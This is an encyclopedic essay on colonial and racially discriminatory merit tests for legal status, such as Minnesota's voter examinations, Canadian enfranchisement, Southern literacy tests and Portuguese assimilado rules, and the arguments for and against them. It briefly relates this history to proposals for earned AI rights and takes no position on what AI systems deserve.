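# Colonial and discriminatory merit tests for civil status, and what they imply for earned AI rights

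## What a merit test for civil status was

A merit test for civil status was an official examination of conduct, culture or competence that members of one group had to pass to get the legal standing other people held from birth. Governments in North America, Africa and Australia ran such tests between the 1850s and the 1960s, mostly on Indigenous peoples, colonized Africans and Black Americans. Civil status here means everything the law lets a person do or protects them from, including owning and selling land, making contracts, voting, moving house, and answering to the ordinary courts rather than special officials. People with a lesser status usually had only some of these capacities.

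Minnesota's first constitution, drafted in 1857 as the territory prepared for statehood, set out a merit test for voting in one clause. The text, in the Minnesota Historical Society's *The Constitution of the State of Minnesota*, lists four classes of voters, all men aged twenty-one or over. The first two were white citizens of the United States and white immigrants who had declared that they intended to become citizens. Men of mixed white and Native ancestry could vote if they had adopted "the customs and habits of civilization". Other Native men (called "Indians" in the laws of the period) needed "the language, customs and habits of civilization", and a district court had to examine them and pronounce them capable of enjoying the rights of citizenship.

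Black men were not on that list, so no test could help them. They got the vote in 1868 through a constitutional amendment, but the wording that the Minnesota Legislature put to the voters kept the court examination for Native men. MinnPost's *Three years after Civil War, Minnesota voters approved black suffrage* (2014) therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the amendment as extending suffrage to all non-white men.

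Sixty years after the convention, the state's highest court had to decide what "civilization" meant. In August 1916, Beltrami County voted on whether to ban the sale of liquor, and the ban lost by 19 votes. Fifty-eight of the voters belonged to the Red Lake band of Chippewa and lived on its reservation. A supporter of the ban went to court to strike out 52 of their votes; the other six voters already held individual plots of reservation land, which made them citizens. Voters of wholly Native ancestry had to be examined by a district court, and nobody claimed that any of them had been. The court therefore had to decide whether the men of mixed ancestry, who didn't need an examination, had adopted the habits of civilization.

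In *Opsahl v. Johnson* (1917), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the Native men in the case had houses built and furnished like those of nearby white settlers, that most could speak English, that they belonged to churches and that they earned their living much as their neighbours did. It still ruled against them, holding that a man had not adopted the habits of civilization until he habitually submitted to the state's laws, which in practice meant moving off the reservation. The justices' argument had some force, because state officials could not tax these men's land or prosecute them for what they did on the reservation, and the justices thought that nobody should help make laws he need not obey. But that argument concerns jurisdiction and would have applied whatever the men's habits were. The justices also conceded that many delegates in 1857 had not thought Native voters needed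 to leave their tribes, so the court was applying a stricter standard under the same wording.

The examination became mostly unnecessary in 1924, when Congress made Native people citizens by birth. By then, Minnesota's first class of voters consisted of United States citizens of any race. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Indian Citizenship Act* includes the 1924 change in a timeline of Native citizenship.

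### Franchise, wardship and trust

In Canadian Indian law, enfranchisement meant that a Native person lost legal Indian status and took on the status of other subjects or citizens. This was broader than the term's meaning in most countries, which is gaining the right to vote. An enfranchised person in Canada might also gain that right if they met the ordinary qualifications.

A ward is someone whose affairs a guardian has legal power to manage, such as an orphaned child. American judges applied the word to Native people as a body, with the federal government as guardian, and the Minnesota justices gave wardship as their reason for treating the Red Lake voters as outside the state's community. A ward could not end the arrangement alone. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Supreme Court says tax-paying Indians can't vote* recounts the case of John Elk, a Native man who had given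 up his tribal affiliation and claimed citizenship by birth. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim in 1884. In a passage that the Minnesota Supreme Court later repeated, it wrote that the nation, not "each Indian for himself", had to decide when its wards were ready for citizenship.

In a trust, one party holds the legal title to property and another has the benefit of it. Under the *Indian General Allotment Act*, which the U.S. Congress first passed in 1887, federal officials divided reservations into individual plots, called allotments, and held each in trust for twenty-five years. During that time the holder had a trust patent and could not sell the land, and the state could not tax it. At the end of the term the holder received a fee patent, which gave full ownership, including the freedom to sell and the duty to pay tax. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913–1920* (1981)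 explains that the fee patent also released the holder from guardianship. Deciding whether someone could own land outright therefore also meant deciding their legal status. Rzeczkowski, in *Burke Act*, describes how Congress tightened this link in 1906. New allottees now became citizens only when they received the fee patent, and the Secretary of the Interior could issue it early to anyone judged competent.

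### The parts of a test

Seven parts of the Minnesota arrangement recur, with variations, in the other schemes.

The default status is the legal position of people in the tested group who have not passed or have not applied. In Minnesota, people with this status could not vote. Both Minnesota and Portuguese Africa assigned it by ancestry. The Portuguese government's *Estatuto dos Indígenas Portugueses das Províncias da Guiné, Angola e Moçambique* (1954) defined *indígenas*, or natives, as black people and their descendants who did not yet have the education and habits that the law presupposed in a Portuguese citizen. The status was personal, so it still applied to an African who travelled to Lisbon. In Angola, according to Country Studies' *Salazar's Racial Politics*, a male *indígena* owed a head tax, and if he could not pay, he had to work for the government for half a year without wages.

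The exempt group held full status without being tested. A white Minnesotan could be illiterate and deep in debt and still vote. Lawmakers in North Carolina later defined their exempt group by descent. The state constitution required would-be voters to read and write any section of it in English, but 50 Constitutions' *Section 4. Qualifications for registration* shows that the rule exempted men who had been eligible to vote on a fixed past date, along with their lineal descendants.

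Any two examiners would apply some of the criteria in the same way, such as being over twenty-one or free from debt, but other criteria left nearly everything to judgment. The Province of Canada's *An Act to encourage the gradual Civilization of the Indian Tribes* (1857) mixed the two kinds. It required a man to speak, read and write English or French well, have some elementary schooling, owe nothing, and be "of good moral character". A man who could not read could qualify instead through sober and industrious habits and three years on probation. One item on the Portuguese list of 1954 was circular, because to stop being an *indígena*, an African had to show the education and habits whose absence made a person an *indígena*.

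The examiner is the official, committee or court that decides whether a candidate passes. Minnesota used judges. The Canadian legislators appointed a panel of three for each tribe: the government's visiting superintendent, the local missionary and a third person chosen by the governor. The governor then decided whether to act on the panel's report. In the Portuguese colonies, an application went to the district governor with an opinion from the local administrator, and a rejected applicant had fifteen days to appeal to a court.

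Depending on the test, a candidate who passed might gain the vote, as in Minnesota, or full title to a plot of land, or mainly relief from the harsher rules that applied to the rest of the group. *Maître de cérémonie colonial* (Tödt, 2025) shows that educated Congolese hoped for such relief from the Belgians. The colonial word for them was *évolués*, literally "evolved", which came from a theory that all cultures develop through the same stages, with Europe the most advanced. From the 1920s onward, colonial writers and officials debated whether to give the *évolués* a legal status that would spare them arbitrary and coercive treatment. The Belgian administration responded with a civic merit card (*carte du mérite civique*) in 1948 and a reformed version of *immatriculation*, or registration under European civil law, in 1952.

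People who passed also lost property, rights or protections. An enfranchised man in Canada received up to fifty acres and a lump sum, but gave up any further share in what his tribe then held and any voice in its affairs. His wife and descendants left the tribe with him, though no commissioner had examined them. An American who received a fee patent lost the protection against taxation and sale. The Red Lake voters would have had to give up their homes on the reservation.

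The last part is whether anyone could undo the result. In the Portuguese territories, a judge could revoke citizenship at the request of the administration, which made the person an *indígena* again. The Canadian legislators of 1857 did not let an enfranchised man return to his former status, although his widow or daughter could rejoin the tribe by marrying one of its members. Minnesota's delegates did not settle the question.

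### How these tests differ from ordinary qualifications

The tests described here applied to only one group and determined a person's general standing, using criteria that had at best a loose connection with any particular right. For example, a man's furniture could affect whether he was allowed to vote on liquor sales. Most legal systems also make people qualify for things, but requirements such as age limits are not usually considered colonial. A minimum voting age applies to everyone, and everyone who lives long enough meets it. A driving test is more demanding, but every would-be driver takes the same one, it covers skills that driving uses, and a person who fails it loses only permission to drive.

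Minnesota's constitution also denied the vote to people under guardianship and to those it called insane, so a white man could be disqualified too. But the law presumed he was capable until someone showed otherwise, while a Native man had to prove his capacity to a court.

Naturalization, the process by which a foreigner becomes a citizen, more closely resembles a merit test for civil status. Many countries test immigrants on language or civic knowledge but exempt citizens by birth, just as the merit tests exempted some people. However, immigrants come from another country and usually keep its citizenship until they gain the new one. Most people who faced the merit tests were in their own homeland. The government that tested them already ruled them, or claimed to, and they had no other state to protect them if they failed.

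### The main regimes

The Southern literacy tests fit the definition least neatly, because on paper they applied to everyone. Mississippi's 1890 convention, where all but one of the delegates were white (Mississippi History Now, *About the Mississippi Constitution of 1890*), wrote a rule for "every elector". From 1892, a voter had to be able to read any section of the state constitution, understand it when someone read it aloud, or give "a reasonable interpretation" of it (Learning for Justice, *Constitution of the State of Mississippi, Article 12*). The text does not mention race. The rule still belongs with the other tests because its second half, known as an understanding clause, let the registrar decide whose interpretation was reasonable, so a registrar who wanted to exempt a group could do so.

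The Portuguese system is older than the 1954 statute. Africans in Mozambique could apply for the status of *assimilado*, a person certified as assimilated, from 1917 to 1961 (*Indígena or Não‐Indígena?*, 2022). Canada's 1857 Act had successors in 1869 and 1876, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gradual Civilization Act* treats them as one continuous policy. In the United States, "certificate of competency" has both a loose and a narrow meaning. In the narrow sense, it is a document that the U.S. Congress (1910) created to remove limits on selling land for Native owners who already had a fee patent.

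| Place | Dates | Legal instrument | Criteria | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | From 1857 | Gradual Civilization Act (1857), Gradual Enfranchisement Act (1869), Indian Act (1876) | In 1857: English or French, schooling, good character, no debts; or sober habits and three years' probation | Superintendent, missionary and one appointee, reporting to the governor |
| Southern United States | 1890 to 1965 | State constitutions, beginning with Mississippi's | Reading a section of the constitution or, in some states, explaining it | Local registrar |
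| United States, Native land | From 1906 | Burke Act (1906); Act of June 25, 1910 | Being "competent and capable" of managing one's own affairs | Secretary of the Interior, with local competency commissions |
| Portuguese Africa | 1917 to 1961 | Colonial regulations, then the statute of 1954 | In 1954: over 18, correct Portuguese, sufficient income, good conduct and "habits", no evasion of military service | District governor; in Guinea, the provincial governor |
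| Belgian Congo | 1948 to 1960 | Civic merit card (1948); reformed *immatriculation* (1952) | Education, and a private life that officials accepted as "civilized" | Colonial administration |

Earned AI rights is the proposal that an AI system should receive legal rights only after showing good conduct or specified abilities. Anyone drafting such a scheme has to settle the same seven parts as the regimes in the table, including who examines and what happens to a system that fails. Governments have seldom tried to sort an excluded class one member at a time on a similar scale. The people in these regimes had an obvious claim to equal treatment, but it is not known whether any AI system has such a claim, so the history is better evidence of how such tests work in practice than of what AI systems deserve.

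## Why governments said full status had to be earned

The officials who ran these tests mostly described them as a way out of a lesser status. They and political writers defended the arrangement with four arguments, about power over other people, protection from fraud, incentives, and fairness between races. The same official often used several at once, but they are easier to assess separately because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

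### Power over other people

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the most careful version of the competence argument in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He started from the harm of leaving anyone out. He argued that a man who has to pay taxes, obey the law and perhaps fight should have his opinion counted, and that even well-meaning rulers will neglect people without a vote, because they are busy and nothing forces them to pay attention. Mill also thought politics educates people. A labourer whose work is all routine learns from political argument that distant events affect his own life, but people without a vote miss this education because nobody tries to persuade them. Mill therefore thought no voting system could be satisfactory for long if it permanently excluded any person or class.

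Mill nevertheless called it "wholly inadmissible" for anyone to vote without being able to read, write and do basic arithmetic. A vote protects the person who casts it, but it is also a share in "power over others, over the whole community". Mill thought nobody should hold that power before acquiring the basic skills needed to look after their own interests and their family's. Because the argument depends on the voter's power over others, it applies far better to voting than to owning land or moving house, where the person most affected is usually the one who holds the right.

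In return, Mill argued, justice required the state to put elementary schooling within everyone's reach, either free or at a price the poorest worker could afford. A man who could not read would then have only his own laziness to blame. But Mill kept the test even where the state had not provided schools. He said that people the state had failed to teach ought to bear the hardship of exclusion, because "universal teaching must precede universal enfranchisement".

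Mill's test was simple. A would-be voter would copy a sentence from an English book and work out a sum in proportion in front of the registrar, under fixed rules and in public view. Mill would have liked voters to know some geography and history too, but most people had no way to learn these subjects and nobody could test them reliably. He expected any attempt to test them to produce "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". He thought it was better to give the vote to everyone, or even to withhold it from everyone, than to let a public officer decide case by case.

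Mill also wanted other conditions, including payment of some tax and about five years without poor relief, and he argued that anyone in ordinary circumstances could meet them all. The conditions applied to the whole population, with no exempt group, so his scheme was a strict but ordinary voting qualification rather than a merit test for civil status.

A government that wanted to keep a whole people under separate law needed a further argument, which Mill had also published. *On Liberty* (1859) argued that the only good reason to force an adult to do anything is to prevent harm to others, but Mill made an exception for children and for societies he considered still in their "nonage", or legal childhood. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he wrote, provided that the ruler aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. The exception ends once people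 can be guided by "conviction or persuasion", after which nobody may coerce them for their own good.

Mill applied this to entire societies and described no way for one person to gain full status before the rest. A merit test can be seen as filling that gap, because a person who has already "improved" need not wait for everyone else. American officials reasoned roughly this way when they reviewed the guardianship of Native people. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs (1917) wrote that the solution was "individual and not collective".

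### Protection from fraud

The protection argument was that the government could harm people by releasing them from its control too early. Someone who cannot sell or mortgage land cannot lose it in a bad bargain. If they gain full control before they understand prices, loans and taxes, they could soon lose the land to buyers who do.

American officials had evidence for this. The Burke Act of 1906 made early full title possible, and the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge of Native affairs, approved nearly every application in 1907 and 1908. It then found that 60 percent of the new owners had lost their land, and it tightened its procedures (McMillen, 2025, *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*).

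In a later report, written after special commissions had begun judging competence, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs wrote that more than two-thirds of new owners were in difficulty because they had been unable or unwilling to cope with the business sense and "selfishness and greed of the more competent whites". Outsiders who wanted the land on the tax rolls or hoped to buy it cheaply were often behind the applications. If such buyers were the danger, giving everybody full title at once would have exposed many more people to them.

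Canadian legislators had similar worries. Under the 1857 Act, a man gave up a separate status that rested partly on an earlier law, which protected Native people in Upper Canada from "imposition" (fraud) and their property from trespass. The Province of Canada did not fully trust its examination either. A man who passed could not sell or mortgage the plot he received, though his creditors could make a claim on it.

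But protection justifies guardianship only while a person needs protecting. Francis Leupp, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, made this point in his 1906 annual report. Until that year, a capable Native landholder could escape "the shackles of wardship" only if Congress passed special legislation, and Leupp wrote that graft and blackmail usually came with it. He considered the department's new power to grant full title perhaps the most important it had ever held over Native people. He thought further legislation to pay competent people their share of tribal money would bring "the beginning of the end", with the number of wards falling every day and at a growing rate.

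Government advisers and Congress both pressed the Indian Bureau to give up its wards, which answers the obvious suspicion that an agency with wards will want to keep them. The Board of Indian Commissioners, which advised the government, wrote that the Bureau should aim at "its own speedy discontinuance". According to *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913–1920*, a House committee told one examiner in 1920 that the agency was accused of prolonging guardianship to keep itself in operation, and warned that it could refute the charge only by helping to remove restrictions.

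Franklin Lane, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1913, was the most impatient of these officials. In *The future of the Indian*, Lane (1915) put much of the blame on the government, which had promised Native people permanent boundaries and then pushed them past those boundaries. He wrote that the Native American had been "spun round like a blindfolded child" for a hundred years. To remedy this, Lane wanted to release everyone who could manage alone from the bureau's care. McMillen recounts that Lane told the commissioner, Cato Sells, that the bureau would give up the care of competent people "irrespective of whether the Indians petition for such action or not".

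Lane and Sells thought guardianship itself did harm. They knew many new owners were losing their land, but they believed these people would now have to work for a living and would end up better off than under continued government care. Respectable reformers shared much of this view. The Indian Rights Association, an influential pressure group, argued in 1914 that Native people would manage the duties of citizenship if given the chance, and it asked Congress for a permanent body to judge who was ready. The government's advisory board hoped Lane would go far enough to force competency on those who qualified. By this stage, officials could impose full status on people who had not asked for it.

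### A reward that others could see

The incentive argument concerns the effect of a merit test on people who have not yet passed it. In the preamble to their 1857 Act, the legislators of the Province of Canada said they aimed to gradually remove "all legal distinctions" between Native people and the Crown's other Canadian subjects. In the meantime, property and the rights that came with it would go to individuals found to want such encouragement and "to have deserved it". The preamble therefore made equality the goal and individual merit the way to reach it. On this reasoning, if everyone received equal status immediately, nobody would have a legal reason to change how they lived, whereas a few visible successes would give everyone else something to work towards.

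The Commissioner of Indian Affairs made the same case more directly in 1917. He argued that releasing competent people from guardianship would save money, leave staff more time for those who still needed help, and give those who remained "a strong motive" to reach the goal themselves. The name of the Belgian Congo's 1948 civic merit card suited this argument because it presented relief from colonial restrictions as an award.

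An official who wants to encourage a way of life will test for it. Mill chose reading and arithmetic because he thought voters needed them. Leupp wanted Native people to earn their living through paid work or farming, so he proposed to make industriousness the main criterion and use it as a "lever" to get them to do so. He would sooner have given full title to a railway labourer than to a man with no settled occupation, whatever their schooling. He knew men who spoke no English but did well as farmers, freighters or boatmen. He thought they deserved title more than someone who worked as an interpreter for ten dollars a month and left his own land uncultivated.

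Incentives work better when people can see the reward, and Lane arranged a public ceremony. He held the first one on the Yankton reservation in South Dakota in May 1916, before about two thousand spectators and a film crew. In the script printed with Lane's letters, he addresses a man by his Native name, has him shoot an arrow and tells him it is his last. Lane then uses the man's English name and gives him a plough, a purse and the American flag. The man repeats that the President has found him "worthy to be a citizen". ND Studies' *Section 9* adds that women received a purse and a sewing bag, and that the organizers chose the bow and arrow because nearly every tribe had used them at some time.

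Some of the candidates seem to have accepted the idea. Several Yankton people had invited Lane to see their "strides of progress and civilization" and assure himself that releasing them was no mistake. When he arrived, he learned that many of those due to receive title had already agreed to sell their land, and he struck twenty-five names off the list. He still gave full title to between 150 and 200 people that day, and was so pleased with the ceremony that he recommended a similar one for immigrants.

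The episode shows that the incentive and protection arguments are hard to reconcile. If guardianship protected people, release from it was a strange reward. An official who made both arguments had to hold that the same legal status helped some people and burdened others, which makes sense only if examiners can reliably tell who belongs in which group.

### A test open to any race

A colour bar excludes people by race, whatever they do. Defenders of merit tests could argue that the tests were better than a colour bar, because people can change their conduct and education but not their ancestry. In 1857 Minnesota had both kinds of rule, a court examination for Native men and a colour bar for Black men.

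Portugal relied on this argument more than the other governments. Since its law defined an *indígena* partly by education and habits, any African could in principle stop being one. By the 1950s, Portuguese politicians and academics had built a national self-image around the idea. They drew on the Brazilian writer Gilberto Freyre, whose theory of Lusotropicalism held that the Portuguese were unusually good at living and mixing with tropical peoples. The anthropologist Jorge Dias, whom the government picked to lead its research on ethnic minorities in the colonies, wrote in 1956 that nobody should confuse Portuguese expansion with the colonialism of the capitalist nations, which he said had based human relations on racial difference. On this view, Portuguese law treated an African differently because of his culture, and once he met the standard he became a Portuguese citizen like any other.

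American officials sometimes argued in similar terms. Leupp's farmers and boatmen were men of wholly Native ancestry, and the later Commissioner of Indian Affairs wrote that degree of blood should not decide who was competent, because many such men were plainly making good use of their land. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs' 1917 standard was also fairly modest on paper, requiring a Native person to be as able to handle their own business as "the average white man".

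The fairness argument is only that a merit test is fairer than permanent exclusion. A supporter would need one of the other arguments to show that the test is also fairer than giving everyone the same status from birth.

### What each argument predicts

If lack of competence kept people out, pass rates should have risen as schooling spread. Mill expected that after a few years his test would exclude only people who hardly cared about voting. A low pass rate proves little by itself, since it could mean that few people had been to school or that examiners were failing people who had. A more useful comparison is between the number of people who had the required education and the number who obtained the status. The same answers should also have earned the same result from any registrar.

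The protection argument implies that people who passed should have benefited, or at least kept what they owned. Heavy losses among them are hard to interpret. The commissioner who reported that two-thirds of new owners could not cope took this as a sign that they had needed a guardian for longer. But officials had declared many of those owners competent, so their losses are also evidence that the officials judged badly. The figures from 1907 and 1908 are weaker evidence about the officials' judgement, because the office approved nearly everyone in those years and hardly examined them.

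For the incentive to work, passing had to bring the equality that governments promised. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs spoke of "business equality with the white people". The newspaper report *Indians to Be Released* quotes an earlier commissioner, Robert Valentine, who went further and hoped that Native people would one day be equal to other Americans "in all respects". If officials and neighbours treated successful candidates no differently than before, others would have had little reason to try. The incentive also depended on people wanting the reward, so if it worked, applications should have grown over time.

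Racially fair tests would have required examiners to judge the same conduct in the same way, whatever a candidate's ancestry, and to ask no more of candidates than the exempt group could manage. Written American policy violated the first condition. In 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs planned to release nearly everyone with at least half white ancestry, apart from the "manifestly incompetent". People with less white ancestry would have to wait for a careful individual investigation.

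## Why critics rejected the tests

Critics of merit tests made three objections, often in the same speech. They said that the tests were a pretext for exclusion, that the exempt group never had to meet the same standard, and that the government had no right to examine these people. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the other two. An examiner might sincerely want African candidates to pass but still demand manners that many settlers lacked. A government might test its whole population honestly, even though those people already had a right to what it was offering.

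### Bad faith

More than twenty years before Mississippi adopted a literacy test, the United States Congress discussed how officials could abuse such tests. Branch's *A Mockery in the Name of a Barrier* traces the debate to May 1864, when the Senate was deciding who should vote in the District of Columbia. Edgar Cowan, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to limit the vote to white men. Lot Morrill of Maine proposed dropping the word "white" and requiring voters to "read and write with facility" instead. Lafayette Foster of Connecticut also thought intelligence was a more reasonable test than colour, though he expected most of the district's Black residents to fail it.

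When the Senate debated Black suffrage again in December 1866, Cowan still opposed it, but he saw how an examiner could cheat. He imagined an election board that would pass any Black man who supported its party and hand the others a section of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, a difficult work of philosophy. George Boutwell of Massachusetts had made a similar point to the House in January 1866. He said officials in his state applied its reading test fairly, but he doubted that examiners in South Carolina or Alabama would find that a Black man could read "when the result is that he must also vote".

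When Congress drafted the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869 to forbid states to deny anyone the vote because of race, some members warned that even an honest test would do great damage. Southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Senator Willard Warner of Alabama said that a property or intelligence requirement could shut out nine tenths of Black men without violating the amendment's "letter or spirit". Oliver Morton of Indiana thought Louisiana and Georgia could exclude forty-nine out of fifty. Mill's rule that teaching must come before voting assumed that the government wanted to teach, but a congressman named Pike had already asked in 1866 what would happen if a state adopted the test and then left Black people without schools.

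Congress came close to banning such tests, as Crum shows in *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment* (2024). In late January Boutwell proposed a ban on education and property requirements, which the House rejected by 95 votes to 45. On 9 February the Senate approved a version by Henry Wilson of Massachusetts that outlawed discrimination by education, property, birthplace and creed as well as race. The House rejected it six days later. On 20 February the House passed its own broad version, which left out education. Its sponsor, John Bingham, wanted to include education but thought the public valued it too highly to accept a ban on education tests. By then the Senate had returned to a narrow text. A committee from both chambers met for three hours and agreed to prohibit discrimination based on race, colour and previous enslavement.

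The ban failed partly because the session was about to end and three quarters of the states had to ratify whatever Congress passed. Boutwell called the narrow version "all that is probably safe for us to undertake now". Education tests also had respectable supporters in the North. Massachusetts and Connecticut had adopted them in the 1850s, and James Garfield, a future president, defended them in the House. *The Nation*, a New York magazine, complained that a ban would declare intelligence unimportant in politics. *Harper's Weekly* expected Southern states to impose a test if they could, but still worried that a ban would make ignorance look harmless. Branch concludes that people who respected literacy were reluctant to ban the test, even when they knew how Southern officials would use it.

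This doesn't mean Congress approved the abuse in advance. According to Crum, the amendment's framers assumed that states would apply any voting qualification evenly. Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan said that a restriction would have to "operate with equal severity upon the white and the black races". Crum argues that the amendment, properly understood, already prohibited tests that officials applied unequally. The legal historian Earl Maltz reads it much more narrowly, as a ban only on laws that openly discriminated by race.

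An honest examiner would have solved the problem of Cowan's election board, particularly if the test was a fixed task that onlookers could check, such as Mill's requirement to copy a sentence and do a sum. But an honest examiner would not have helped much if legislators had chosen a reading test because they knew who could not read, since accurate marking would still have excluded the people they meant to exclude.

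Two scholars of colonialism explain how a test could be a pretext even if no official lied about a candidate. In *The Nation and Its Fragments* (1993), the Indian political theorist Partha Chatterjee argued that colonial states claimed to bring modern, universal institutions but depended on a "rule of colonial difference". They had to keep rulers and ruled apart as different kinds of people, because that difference was their reason for ruling. He defined the imperial prerogative in *Empire and Nation Revisited* (2005) as the power to declare the colony an exception to the usual rules. In *Empire as a practice of power*, Çubukçu and Chatterjee discuss early Indian campaigners, including Rammohan Roy, who hoped to win liberty and equality as subjects of the British Crown, a hope Chatterjee considered doomed.

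The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani argues that colonial governments in Africa ruled through division. His account differs from the more charitable view that colonial rule hadn't gone far enough, which he raises in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) by asking whether Europe's mission in Africa was merely "left half finished". Under direct rule, he argues, colonial governments denied Africans rights on grounds of race, and under indirect rule they governed them through "customary" authorities. He regards these as two forms of the same despotism. He calls the result a bifurcated state, which *Reading Mahmood Mamdani in a Decolonizing World* describes as civil law for settlers in the towns and customary law for Africans in the countryside.

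If Chatterjee and Mamdani are right, a colonial government could let a few people pass, and might even welcome them as proof that anyone could, but letting most people pass would have meant giving up the separate system through which it ruled. It would therefore tend to add requirements or intermediate grades as more people came near the standard. Portuguese policy gives some support for this. Huo and Souza Neto (2026) report in *Fanonian analysis of the Statute of Portuguese Indigenous Peoples* that Marcelo Caetano, later Portugal's prime minister, sorted Africans into four groups in a training course for colonial administrators in 1952 and 1953. Officials worried most about Africans who had left their traditional communities without qualifying as *assimilados*, and the government considered creating a halfway status for them.

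American land policy fits the theory badly, because Lane was eager to end guardianship and buyers were waiting for the land. So a government will keep the pass rate low only if it benefits from keeping people in the default status, for example as cheap labour. If it or its supporters gain more from releasing them, a government acting in bad faith could declare too many people competent.

### Unequal standards

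Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, gave his speech *What the Black Man Wants* to the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society in Boston on 26 January 1865. He accused those who called Black people inferior of bad faith, describing the charge as "an old dodge" and pointing out that the Normans had once said the same of the Anglo-Saxons. But he then admitted that many Black people were ignorant, and compared them with people who could already vote. If a Black man knew "as much when he is sober as an Irishman knows when drunk", Douglass said, he knew enough to vote.

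The joke relied on a prejudice that had already shaped Massachusetts law. Branch explains that the state adopted its literacy test in 1855 under the Know-Nothings, an anti-immigrant party alarmed mainly by the Irish. Most other states had no literacy test for white men.

Douglass also argued that if a Black man knew enough to be hanged, pay taxes or carry a musket for the Union, he knew enough to vote. This works better as an argument about consistency than about competence. Legislators held these men fully responsible under the law while treating them as too ignorant to help choose who made it. The argument about competence is weak because a soldier can fight bravely without being able to judge a tax bill.

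Testing everyone would remove the unequal standard and might also keep the test reasonable, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a requirement many of them would fail. Wilson told the Senate in 1869 that the Massachusetts test had become "almost a dead letter" because people there thought it unjust. However, the law would have to apply to everyone in practice, not just on paper as in Mississippi.

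Even a test that officials applied equally would have favoured people who had been to school. In 1866 Glenni Scofield, a Pennsylvania congressman, challenged the case against Black voters. He argued that if slaveholders had really believed Black people could not learn, they would not have needed to threaten prison for anyone who taught them. States that had kept Black people illiterate by law could hardly treat that illiteracy as a neutral fact about them.

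### No authority to examine

Douglass said Black men wanted the vote because "it is our right, first of all". Without it, he said, a freed man held his liberty "as a privilege, not as a right", and other people could take it away. He was also attacking a policy already in force in Union-occupied Louisiana, where General Nathaniel Banks controlled freed people's wages and working conditions. Banks defended this as preparing them for independence, but Douglass called it slavery under another name. When people asked what the country should do with Black people, he answered, "Do nothing with us!"

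Douglass also disputed the idea, assumed by American and Canadian officials, that withholding a right would encourage people to earn it. He thought people judged their own abilities largely by what others expected of them, so a government that declared them unfit would teach them to aim low. Each view could be true of different people, but Douglass's is a reason to expect harm from a test even if every examiner is fair.

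Part of Douglass's case depended on the country he lived in. He said that under a monarchy he would have felt no special stigma in lacking a vote, because most other people lacked one too, but in a country that claimed to believe in universal suffrage, exclusion marked him as inferior. By that reasoning, exclusion from voting would have been a smaller insult in Portugal, which was a dictatorship in 1954. Liability to forced labour would still have marked people as inferior, because white Portuguese were free of it from birth.

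The sociologist and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois was more concerned with what a government loses by excluding people. In *Of the Ruling of Men* (1920), he argued that even the best aristocracies had failed because they did not know what the people needed and had no way to find out. A man may not understand the cause of his trouble or how to cure it, but "he alone knows how that hurt feels". A state that excludes women or Black people therefore lacks knowledge that only they can supply. Du Bois's example was the white South, which claimed to be the guardian of Black people there but failed to protect them from cheating and lynching.

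An accurate examination would not recover this knowledge. It might even exclude the most useful part of it, because the people who fail are likely to be those whose lives differ most from the examiners' and whose problems the examiners know least about.

Du Bois also reversed Mill's order of events. He thought that political power leads to popular education, citing the public schools that Black and white labourers in the South set up as soon as they had the vote after the Civil War. He acknowledged that Reconstruction had also brought "theft and bribery and incompetency". He accepted that a government might exclude some people temporarily while it taught them, or to avoid a sudden rush of inexperienced voters, which brings him closer to Mill than his rhetoric suggests. His argument doesn't rule out every test, but it implies that each exclusion is a loss to the whole country and that the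 government has a duty to end it quickly.

Douglass and Du Bois regarded the excluded as already members of the nation. Other critics denied the examiner's authority because they belonged to a different political community. The Six Nations in Canada, for example, described themselves as allies of the Crown with their own government. Immediate citizenship for everyone would have given Douglass what he asked for, but it would have forced on the Six Nations a status they had refused. Du Bois thought women needed the vote even if many did not want it. That is reasonable for people who share a state, but a nation defending its independence could see it as another version of Lane's plan to release people who had not asked to be released.

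The Martinican writers Aimé Césaire and Frantz Fanon drew attention to what a successful candidate had to give up. Césaire, a poet and politician, thought colonization turned the colonized into things and brutalized the colonizers. Fanon, a psychiatrist, wrote that colonizers would call people civilized only after they had renounced their own values and taken on the colonizers' language and habits. He also described how Black people under colonial rule learned to see themselves through white eyes. Huo and Souza Neto apply these ideas to the Portuguese statute of 1954, which tasked the state with transforming the "primitive customs" of Africans.

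Their study interprets the law through Fanon's theory, so it is better evidence of what the Portuguese demanded than of how *assimilados* felt about it. Some educated Africans wanted the status, and many *évolués* in the Belgian Congo complained that they had received too little of it. The criticism also applies more to tests of habits and private life than to tests of arithmetic. But where officials did test a way of life, more honest testing would have demanded more of candidates, because they could no longer have passed by keeping up appearances. Testing everyone would still have demanded more of Africans, because a Portuguese settler could have passed by living as his parents had, while an African would have had to stop doing so.

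## Did few pass because few were ready? Assimilados in Portuguese Africa

In 1950 Angola had about 4 million African inhabitants, and according to Country Studies fewer than 31,000 of them were *assimilados*. Such a low total could mean that most Africans were not yet ready for the status, as defenders of Portuguese rule believed, but it could also mean that examiners turned away people who met the standard, or that many such people never applied. The fullest records on this question come from Mozambique, where officials began issuing certificates of assimilation in 1917.

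### From reputation to paperwork

Before then, educated Africans in Mozambique could usually escape native status without a certificate. A decree of 1894 counted people as *indígenas* only if they had two native parents and their own education and customs did not set them apart from most of their race. Zamparoni, in *Frugalidade, moralidade e respeito*, traces how later rules gave more weight to appearance. A 1914 firearms regulation, for example, covered anyone with African features who could not prove other ancestry. Even so, the best-known black and mixed-race families in Lourenço Marques, the colonial capital, exercised most of a citizen's rights, because officials knew them and could see that they lived much as Europeans did.

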